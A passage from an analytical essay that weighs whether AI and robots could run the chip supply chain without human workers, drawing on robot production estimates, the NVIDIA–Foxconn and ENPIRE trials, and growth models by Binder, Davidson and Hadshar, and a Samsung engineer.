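| Insulating film for packages | Ajinomoto, for nearly all of it | Other films, after months of testing |
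| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Graphics memory, at about a quarter of the speed |
| Very pure quartz | Mainly two companies in Spruce Pine | Synthetic quartz, at a higher price |
| Photoresist for EUV | A few companies, mostly Japanese | One another's products, after adjusting the process |
| Wafers | Five large companies | One another's products |
| Large transformers | Many companies | One another's products, after a long wait |

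ASML's position may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips.

One missing input can stop the chain because the inputs can't stand in for one another. If each chip needs an amount *a*ᵢ of input *i*, and the supply of that input is *x*ᵢ, the number of chips is at most

*Q* = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ).

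A fab with enough wafers, gases and power for 1,000 chips but enough photoresist for only 100 can make only 100 chips. The more inputs production needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be missing. If each of ASML's 900 product suppliers had a 99.9 percent chance of delivering in a given month, independently of the others, all of them would deliver in only 41 percent of months.

ASML doesn't stop in the other 59 percent, because companies hold stocks, repair what they can and help suppliers that get into trouble. The industry got through the loss of Ukrainian neon and the flood in Spruce Pine the same way. AI could do much of this work, such as finding another supplier, working out a new recipe and planning the tests. But in both cases the damage was local, and factories elsewhere still had their workers. If people disappeared from every link at once, stocks would keep production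 going for a while, but another supplier could help only if robots were already running its plant.

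## Could robots take over the physical work?

Robots with arms, legs and cameras are already on sale, but few of them do much useful work. Running a fab or a power plant without people would require a great many robots that can handle unfamiliar objects and keep working for years. Researchers disagree about which of these requirements is hardest to meet.

### Brains or bodies?

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra points out that companies already make thousands of humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people. She asks whether they are useless because of bad bodies or bad brains, and leans towards brains. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful.

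Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, similarly argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI system able to do every remote job would need to be good at real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could also operate a robot. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but people had to program every movement in advance. Fairly simple machines can do skilled work when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable.

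Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A split hook has no sense of touch, but its wearer can feel the pull of the cable and usually has another hand. Many early manipulators had mechanical linkages that let the operator feel resistance. Surgical robots are better evidence for Binder, because for about two decades most of them gave surgeons almost no sense of touch, and surgeons learned to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. But they had an assistant beside the patient to change the instruments.

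Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and even picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Fortune (2025) reports that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and that Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks also stresses the difficulty of dexterity, and predicts in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them.

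Collier, the moderator, understands Brooks's argument to be partly about data. A video of someone plugging in a cable shows where the fingers go but not how hard they push, and robots lack the sensors to record that force. Others reply that a robot doesn't need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than eyes, but they make up for this with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot could similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but he thinks they won't look like people or today's humanoids.

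Lee's other objection is that robots aren't durable enough. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal from injuries such as a cut finger. Better control would help only indirectly, for example by letting robots repair one another, though they would still need spare parts.

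Lee also cites Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches along pavements. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere by now. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. This shows that a robot can work and still spread slowly, but Lee can't say exactly why it happened, so the case doesn't show that repair costs were to blame.

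Having skilled people operate today's robots remotely would be a fairly direct test of this dispute. If they could do a fab technician's job this way, the robots' hardware would be good enough and they would need only better control, which would count against Lee and Brooks. Failure even after long practice would count against Cotra and Binder, though an AI system might eventually control the robots better than a person can.

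Cotra says she would expect the robot path to take longer if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next few years. She would also like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand, because a lack of funding is a smaller obstacle than a lack of know-how. Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids became common, even with poor hands, because people could then redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

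Binder similarly suggests that engineers could mount tools directly on a robot's arm. Data centres have done something like this for decades with tape libraries, where a simple robot fetches identically shaped storage cartridges from known positions. A fab or a server plant would have to replace or adapt a lot of equipment to get the same benefit.

### Robots that build servers

Electronics factories long ago automated the easier part of assembly, which is placing small components on circuit boards. Sprovieri (2024), in *Cobots Automate Electronics Assembly*, reports that the best machines place 100,000 an hour, accurate to 0.04 millimetres. But assembly lines around the world still had a few workers fitting connectors and other awkwardly shaped parts by hand.

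In October 2026, NVIDIA described a trial that involved connectors. NVIDIA and Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer also known as Hon Hai, taught robots to assemble the test trays for checking GB300 computing systems before they go to customers. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reports that the robots raised the success rates of critical steps. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, gives the figures in *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026).

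In one task, a robot picks up a busbar (a metal bar that carries power), puts it in place and fastens it with screws at 16 points. It succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, against a target of 99.5 percent, and took 160 seconds, against a target of 124 seconds. In the other task, robots plug in four cables. They succeeded 90 to 95 percent of the time and averaged 40 seconds per cable, or 160 seconds for all four, against a target of 72 seconds for all four.

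If the 90 to 95 percent success rate applies to each cable separately, the robots would connect all four without a failure only 66 to 81 percent of the time. Even the 99.5 percent target would be too low for a long job with nobody nearby. At that rate, the robots would complete 100 steps without a failure only 61 percent of the time, so they would also have to notice and correct their mistakes.

NVIDIA chose the test trays because their design changes often and it makes relatively few of them, so a fixed assembly line would not be worth building. That makes the trays a good test of adaptable robots. NVIDIA does not consider the system ready for mass use, partly because of trouble coordinating the arms. ServerNews does not report how long the robots ran or how often people had to step in, so it is unclear how long the robots could work alone.

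A laboratory project shows how AI might improve such robots with less human help. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of up to eight two-armed robots. People first helped the agents set up each task. An agent used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write one program that checked whether an attempt had worked and another that returned the objects to their starting positions. The agents then ran experiments on the real robots, studied the failures and rewrote the training code themselves.

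The robots reached a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as putting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide and cutting a zip tie. The agents took more than an hour and a half to get close to perfect on the pin task with one robot, and about 40 minutes with eight robots trying different ideas and sharing the best ones. Using eight robots took disproportionately more computing. The results support Cotra and Binder because the robots improved through better control, with no change to their bodies.

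But the 99 percent figure allows eight retries. If eight attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44 percent of the time would complete the task 99 percent of the time. ENPIRE's attempts aren't independent, since the robot has seen what went wrong. Recovering from a mistake is a useful skill, but less so if the first mistake bends a connector. For the pins, the agents also had to achieve 50 successes in a row, but a run that short is consistent with a failure rate as high as 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

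The real world was also harder than simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in a simulator, but two failed on a real robot when they had to rely on hand-written rules. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that researchers now use simulation to teach robots finer tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables, after years of using it mainly for walking and other movement. ENPIRE's result suggests that robots trained this way will also need a good deal of practice on real parts.

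ENPIRE's robots also plugged GPUs into thin sockets on a motherboard, which is similar to a job in data-centre repair. The 99 percent figure may not apply to that task. The automatic reset also starts the robot at the most difficult step, whereas a repair robot would first have to find the faulty server, disconnect it and remove the old part.

Regular work in factories is harder to judge. NVIDIA describes wheeled humanoids operating in Foxconn's factories, where they pick up and place parts and tighten screws with controlled force. "Operating" could mean anything from one trial station to a full shift's work. In 2025 Tom's Hardware reported a plan to have humanoids at Foxconn's Houston server plant by early 2026, but did not specify what kind or how many. *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* (Liao, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Foxconn was giving robots less attention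 at its annual technology show than the year before, and emphasising industrial and medical robots over two-legged ones.

GlobalFoundries' Spot robots have a longer record of regular work in fabs, but they only inspect.

### How many robots could factories make?

Even if robots became able to do most manual work, factories would still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate robot production in 2025 and how fast it had been growing.

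| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth rate for humanoids is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

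Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is a realistic time to build a robot factory in China if funding is unlimited. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting an existing car factory can take as little as six to ten months.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb with enough force. The study's basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type used in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, so there are enough for

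3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000

humanoids. Another type, used in elbows, gives the same limit, because the world makes about 2 million and each robot needs four. This is about 30 times the output of humanoids in 2025, but it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid and none into other machines.

The dispute about hands matters here because the basic humanoid doesn't have very dexterous ones. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motors and similar parts that produce movement) in each hand. If the rest of the industry did the same, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Robots with simple hands would be easier to make in large numbers, which favors Binder's view but is a problem if Brooks is right about dexterity.

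Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling production every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. In the most comparable past cases, such as fighter planes in the Second World War, a similar shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Humanoid production would then grow 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, it would reach roughly 9 to 33 million a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

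Limits on factories and reducers lower the estimate. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. According to the study, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

All of these figures are for factories run by people. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate the plants, not counting workers at component suppliers. The study also mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production later. Its estimates therefore show how quickly people could build robots for a population of AIs to control, but they don't show that the AIs could replace those robots without people.

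The number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. With steady production, the number in service is the yearly output multiplied by the average working life. If 10 million were made each year and each lasted five years, there would eventually be 50 million in service. If each lasted only a week, as in the worst case Lee describes, no more than about 190,000 would be working at once. Repairs would raise that number, but they would also take up many of the robots' working hours.

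### The last 1 percent

Even good, durable robots might not replace everyone. Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler machine is already cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. A robot bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of a job if someone puts a box of parts next to it. As machines improve, a company might automate 95 or 99 percent of the work and hire people for the rest, then expand the whole system.

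Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people at $30 an hour, or about $60,000 a year each. Automating 99 percent of their work saves $59.4 million a year. The remaining ten people cost $600,000 a year and do odd jobs that have little in common. If automating those jobs cost $12 million, the factory would need 20 years to recover the money, so it would probably keep the ten people. By Cotra's measure, the factory would still fall short of adequacy if its machines couldn't run without them.

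Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He thinks someone would probably have automated the last task by then. This argument works better for growth than for self-sufficiency, because the economy would need people throughout that growth. It also depends on workers being able to move to where the work is. Lee's examples of such work include climbing telephone poles, crawling through narrow spaces to connect fibre-optic cables, and doing whatever the machines can't do at a particular mine in Chile.

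Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these odd jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions from the same broad training. If the $12 million paid for a skill that 1,000 similar factories could use, each would pay $12,000 to save $600,000 a year. The return on automating the last jobs therefore depends heavily on whether engineers have to solve them one by one. It also depends on wages, because once an expanding economy had run out of spare workers, the factory's ten remaining workers could ask for far more than $30 an hour.

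Lee treats demand for humanoid robots as the early sign. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will take it as evidence that people still have an essential role. Foxconn's turn toward specialised machines fits that pattern so far. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress as long as they took over more of the work. She would like someone to measure how many people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions.

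### When a mistake costs more than the wages

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, since $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of that person's work. This is correct if the robot works as fast as the person and its mistakes cost no more than the person's.

Let *w* be the wages that a robot saves on one job, *D* the cost of damaging the equipment, and *q* the extra chance that the robot causes such damage, compared with a person. Leaving aside the price of the robot, it saves money only if

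*q* < *w*/*D*.

At $30 an hour, a person who connected the four cables in NVIDIA's test tray in the target time of 72 seconds would earn 60 cents. If a damaged connector costs $3,000 in repairs and delay, using a robot instead loses money when it damages over one more tray in every 5,000 than the person would. A robot that failed on one tray in 200 would reach that limit if only one in 25 of its failures caused damage.

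Fab maintenance pays higher wages, but mistakes cost much more. Suppose two technicians, each paid $50 an hour, spend eight hours servicing an etching machine, for a total of $800. If a badly fitted seal stops production and costs $1 million, a robot that made just one extra mistake like this in 1,250 jobs would cancel out the savings on wages. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below that, the robot would have to do about 3,750 jobs without a mistake. A fab with 100 such machines, each serviced four times a year, would need more than nine years to do that many jobs. Ten such fabs could do them in about a year if they were willing to share their results.

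Robots could also save money by preventing mistakes that technicians make. Lam's Dextro already fits some parts more accurately than technicians do. If a robot prevented one $1 million mistake in every 1,250 jobs, the fab would save as much as it pays technicians for those jobs.

Companies will compare robots with human technicians for as long as they can hire people. An AI population on its own would have no technicians, and it might accept a good deal of breakage if the alternative were not running a fab at all. Robots could therefore become able to maintain a fab, though badly, years before any company had a reason to install them.

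## How fast could automated factories multiply?

If AI and robots could do every job in factories, mines and power stations, workers would no longer be scarce, and industry's growth would depend on how quickly existing factories could make the equipment for new ones. Binder calculates that such an economy could double its output about once a year. The Samsung engineer expects very capable AI and robots to raise the annual growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 14 percent to about 18 percent at most. Much of the gap comes from the estimates' different periods and assumptions, but part of it is a real disagreement.

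### An economy that makes only machines and chips

Binder's method combines the work of Wassily Leontief and John von Neumann. In the 1930s Leontief began recording what each industry buys from the others. Von Neumann later worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

The calculation needs two tables. Table *A* lists what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of output, such as the steel in a car. Table *B* lists what the industry has to own for each dollar of yearly output, such as the press that shapes the steel. (In some accounts of von Neumann's model, including QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, *B* stands for output instead.) If *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output and nobody consumes anything, then

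*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*.

Industry uses up *Ax* of its output, and the rest becomes new capital. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, together they need *gBx* of new capital each year.

Here are invented figures for an economy with only two industries.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Machine industry | Chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine parts used up | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Chips used up | $0.10 | $0.10 |
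| Machines owned | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Chips owned | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Suppose an economy makes $400 of machines and $100 of chips a year. The two industries use up $200 of machines and $50 of chips, which leaves $200 and $50 to invest. They already own $400 of machines and $100 of chips, so both stocks can grow at a rate of 50% a year.

A different mix would do worse. If the economy made $450 of machines and $50 of chips, it would use up all $50 of chips. Its stock of chips couldn't grow, and the extra machines would be useless without them. To find the best mix, let *r* be the output of machines per dollar of chips, and set the growth rates of the two stocks equal:

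(0.6*r* − 0.4)/(0.5*r* + 2) = (0.9 − 0.1*r*)/(0.2*r* + 0.2).

The solution is *r* = 4, which gives *g* = 0.5. With any other mix, one of the stocks grows more slowly and holds the other back. Because new capital immediately helps to make more capital, the growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is

ln 2/*g* = 0.693/0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

Wear and delay both lengthen this. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, replacing it takes 0.1 of the 0.5, so *g* falls to 0.4 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. If new capital also takes *L* years to start working, the economy has to set the goods aside when it is still smaller by a factor of *e*^(*gL*). The growth rate then satisfies

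(*g* + 0.1)*e*^(*gL*) = 0.5.

With a delay of six months, *g* is about 0.325 and the economy doubles in 2.1 years. With a delay of a year, it doubles in 2.5 years.

### Binder's 402 industries

For the real calculation, Binder used US government tables for 2017, which track 402 industries. The technical series behind the essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of them and adds robots and computing as industries that replace workers. A robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it can work day and night. An eight-GPU server costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and replaces about 130 people.

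The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds more costs. Doubling times are in brackets.

| Included in the calculation | Plants run their present hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
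| Construction delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Some output consumed by people | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder uses the figures in the fourth row to claim that the economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays. Less detailed data for other rich countries give similar results, with an average doubling time of 1.3 years if labour is free.

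The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. Extra factories would be of little use without extra workers. In an economy growing at full speed, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

Oil is the resource most likely to run short, since building four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining oil. If nuclear power or solar panels with batteries replaced fossil fuels, the growth rate, ignoring construction delays, would fall from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50 a year, which still means doubling in about a year and a half.

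Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that these rates are too low, because companies chose today's methods when workers were expensive. A steel mill of 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, a worthwhile trade if robots made labour cheap. Binder combines older methods with other savings, such as not building offices, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. This result is less secure, partly because the estimates of how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment by making it less durable came from a language model and weren't based on measurements.

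### How long would the first doubling take?

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metal and buildings. Today's economy would have to change a great deal first. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder begins with a simple case in which investors put a share *s* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y* into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. After *t* years, the sector's capital is

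*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector makes as much as the old economy. If that takes $3 of capital per dollar of yearly output, the time is

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + 3*g*/*s*).

The United States puts about 13 percent of its output into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of that went into the automated sector and *g* were 0.6, the first doubling would take 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 percent of output, it would take 12.5 years. (Binder's figures are about five and twelve years.) Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 therefore delays the first doubling by only eight years, because the sector produces most of its own growth.

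Binder then models the change with 71 groups of industries, while people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because these industries are a small part of the economy. Electricity and other utilities are already large and need a lot of capital, so their output takes four to five years to double with plausible delays and saving. If people reinvest half of all output and new capital takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

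All these times start from the day when AI and robots can do every job in production. They are not estimates of when that day might come.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which its authors call a rough research note, describes what might happen before and after that day. In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and companies about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers who lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase in physical output, which Davidson and Hadshar round to tenfold.

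A tenfold increase in output seems high, because good instructions don't give workers better equipment, and producing that much would take far more steel and electricity. In US manufacturing, a plant that outperforms 90 percent of its rivals makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder more cautiously assumes that AI could close only about a third of that gap.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year, though in one place they conclude that "a few years" is more likely. The third stage relies on microscopic machines that might copy themselves in days, as fruit flies can.

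Davidson and Hadshar reach the one-year figure in two ways. The first compares what US factories produce with what they own. They report that manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures must be in trillions. According to the Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*, manufacturers spent $314.3 billion on new buildings and equipment that year, which is 58 times the reported capital. Hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data.

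The slip doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the ratio:

5.4/2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This estimate leaves out two things that roughly cancel. Continuous reinvestment compounds the growth and shortens the doubling time to 1.4 years, but if a tenth of the capital also wears out each year, the doubling time rises back to about 1.8. Davidson and Hadshar get down to one year by assuming that AI would run factories well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Binder gets a similar figure without that assumption. Binder's method is also better, because much of what factories make is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build a factory.

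The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot works day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the best workers. A $100,000 robot earning $240,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. But building another robot takes a factory and a supply of parts as well as money. Davidson and Hadshar add the cost of new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

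Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first lasted a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Something would stop it first, but the learning curve can't show what or when. In their most aggressive scenario, the number of robots ends up doubling in less than a second. They add that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and limit overall growth.

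### The Samsung engineer's 18 percent

The Samsung engineer imagines that, from tomorrow, AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots are available. Without these changes, SEMI expects the world's capacity to make chips at 7 nanometres or finer to grow by 14 percent a year. The engineer thinks they would raise that rate by 20 to 30 percent, to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent a year. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of 5.3.

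The engineer bases these figures on experience in the industry and on reading about how long fabs take to expand, not on a growth model, and admits that the 20 to 30 percent is a guess. The guess covers only the next two or three years. A leading fab takes two to four years to build, so most of the capacity that could open in that time is already under construction. The engineer also assumes that ASML's suppliers would still be slow to expand, even with AI's help. After three years, capacity would have grown by 59 to 65 percent, compared with 48 percent without the AI and robots.

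Binder's figure of one doubling a year describes a later period, when robots have already built the factories that supply other factories. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output can't double in the first two years. So the engineer could be right about the next three years, and Binder could be right about a later period, such as the 2040s, if full automation came early enough.

They do disagree about how fast the makers of very specialised machines can expand. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, or about 75 percent growth a year. Binder's model, which has plants running day and night and includes construction delays, shows every industry, including chip equipment, growing by about 80 percent a year. Binder's forecast therefore assumes that growth close to the rate that would make the engineer reconsider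 happens every year. ASML's present plan, with people doing the work, is to add about 30 percent in 2027.

### Does the average hide the chip industry?

Binder's model of the transition puts chips in a broad electronics group and the machines that make them in a broad machinery group. When machinery doubles within months in the model, the capacity to build EUV machines grows as easily as the capacity to build tractors. The tables with 398 industries are finer, but each industry's capital needs still come from one of about 70 parent groups. This method gives a fab the same capital needs per dollar of output as a plant that assembles electronic equipment, although a fab almost certainly needs more.

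In the discussion under Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to slow growth much in the long run, but conceded that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector".

Binder's reply holds up well if the only problem is expensive chips. In one version of the model, robots are ten times as expensive and each AI worker uses ten times as much computing. If plants run day and night and there are no construction delays, those changes raise the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

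It also holds up fairly well against long delays. Suppose a fab takes two years to become useful while the economy grows at 0.59 a year. The economy then has to commit *e*^(0.59 × 2), or about 3.3, times as much capital to fabs as it would without the delay. If fabs were 2 percent of all capital, total capital needs would rise by less than 5 percent. Part 3 of Binder's series gives each industry its own delays, including extra time to get a new fab working and 90 days to process a wafer, and finds a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 from a simpler treatment. Binder leaves out order backlogs, on the grounds that they show how long the queue is and not how long the work takes. That makes sense for the long run, but during the transition the queue for an EUV machine could delay a new fab.

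A firm limit on the growth of chip production would be much more serious. Suppose every robot needs chips and chip output can't grow more than 30 percent a year. If the designs stay the same, the number of robots can't grow faster than that for long either, no matter how small a part of the economy chips are.

The economy could get around such a limit by using older kinds of chip. One reader pointed out that these might be much easier to make in quantity than chips that need EUV. Doing without EUV would take about three times as much power and several times as many chips, which is less than the tenfold increase in Binder's expensive case. But the older processes also depend on specialised machines, whose makers would have to expand too.

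How much this matters depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain. At that level, replacing 100 million workers would take about 770,000 servers, or roughly six million GPUs, fewer than companies have already installed. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At its upper end, 100 times the central estimate, the same workforce would need over 600 million GPUs, and chips could easily be the slowest part of the expansion. A better test of Binder's result would give advanced chips and the machines that make them their own rows in the model, using their real capital needs and starting from today's production.

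### One task in twenty

Binder expects that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 would keep production growing until it was 20 times as large. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take about five years at 1.2 years each. Engineers would have that long to automate the last task.

This depends on the freed workers being able to do that task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out a model that shows what happens if they can't. It borrows a definition of a bottleneck from the economist Pascual Restrepo. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work does too, or when a little more of it becomes unlimitedly valuable. The model also limits how much of each kind of work gets done by the number of people who have the skill:

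Σ *L*(ω) ≤ *H*(*s*).

Here *L*(ω) is the labour that goes into task ω, the sum covers all tasks that need skill *s*, and *H*(*s*) is the supply of people with that skill.

If polishing mirrors for EUV machines is the last task that still needs people, and only 1,000 people can do it, workers freed from other jobs can't help until they are trained. Unless something can replace the mirrors, the output of EUV machines can grow only as fast as the number of polishers. If training doubles that number every two years, output will also take two years to double, even if everything else could double in 1.2 years.

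Often there is a partial substitute, which softens the limit without removing it. Suppose machines do 95 percent of the work and people do 5 percent, with output

*Y* = 1/(0.95/*M* + 0.05/*H*),

where *M* and *H* are the amounts of machine work and human work, both starting at 1. If *M* rises to 100 and *H* stays the same, output rises only 17-fold. Even with unlimited machine work, it can't rise more than 20-fold.

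The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and include them in a model of the whole economy, including research. They fit the model to historical data and find that automation speeds up growth slowly, because people still do some of the tasks and improve much more slowly than machines. In an earlier version of their paper, output is 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the speed-up.

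Jones and Tonetti's result doesn't contradict Binder's main calculation, because Binder assumes that no human tasks are left in production, while they describe an economy that reaches that point gradually. Their result is evidence against the idea that nearly complete automation would bring most of the growth, unless workers can move as freely as Binder supposes.

### Wafers and computing power

The Samsung engineer's 14 percent figure measures growth in the number of wafers that fabs can process. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

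The two rates can differ because computing power also depends on what the wafers are for and how good the chips are. If *W* is the number of leading-edge wafers, *s* the share that become AI chips, and *p* the computing power from each of those wafers, the total is

*C* = *WsP*,

with *P* standing for *p* averaged over all the AI chips that fabs make in a year. If *W* grows by 14 percent, the other two must together grow about 2.2-fold to give 2.5.

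Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes a similar distinction between using AI to design better chips and using AI and robots to build more of them. Better chips can make a large difference quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects that growth to slow.

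Over the next few years, extra wafers would add little to the growth in computing power. If wafer capacity grew by 18.2 percent a year, the engineer's upper estimate, instead of 14 percent, the computing power of new AI chips would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. It would double every 8.7 months instead of every nine.

Computing power is already growing faster than the 14-month doubling time in Binder's automated economy, where technology stands still and more computing power has to come from more chips. But part of today's growth can't last. If AI chips used a tenth of all leading-edge wafers and their share doubled every year, they would use every wafer in a little over three years. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as engineers improved the chips and the industry built more fabs.

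## How far can AI improve computers through software alone?

Engineers can also get more out of the chips they already have by changing the code that runs on them. A company can install a faster program on thousands of servers within days. If those servers run AI systems that do AI research, the systems can use the computing time saved to look for the next improvement. Some researchers think this loop could make AI far more capable within months without adding chips. Others expect it to slow down or run short of computing power.

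### How an unchanged chip does more work

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a program has to double every number in a long list and then add one. A simple version uses two kernels. The first reads each number from memory, doubles it and writes it back, and the second reads it again, adds one and writes it back. Each number makes four trips between the memory and the processor. A single kernel that does both jobs needs only two trips, so it takes about half the time to do the same arithmetic.

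NVIDIA's B200 can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its memory supplies only about 8 trillion bytes in that time. If a task needs *F* trillion operations and moves *B* trillion bytes, it takes at least

*T* = max(*F*/2,250, *B*/8) seconds.

Memory is therefore the bottleneck unless the program performs about 280 operations for every byte it moves. The combined kernel performs two operations per four bytes, so the arithmetic units are still idle more than 99 percent of the time.

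A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, can combine simple kernels automatically. But compilers mostly follow general rules, so they miss improvements that depend on the details of a particular chip and task.

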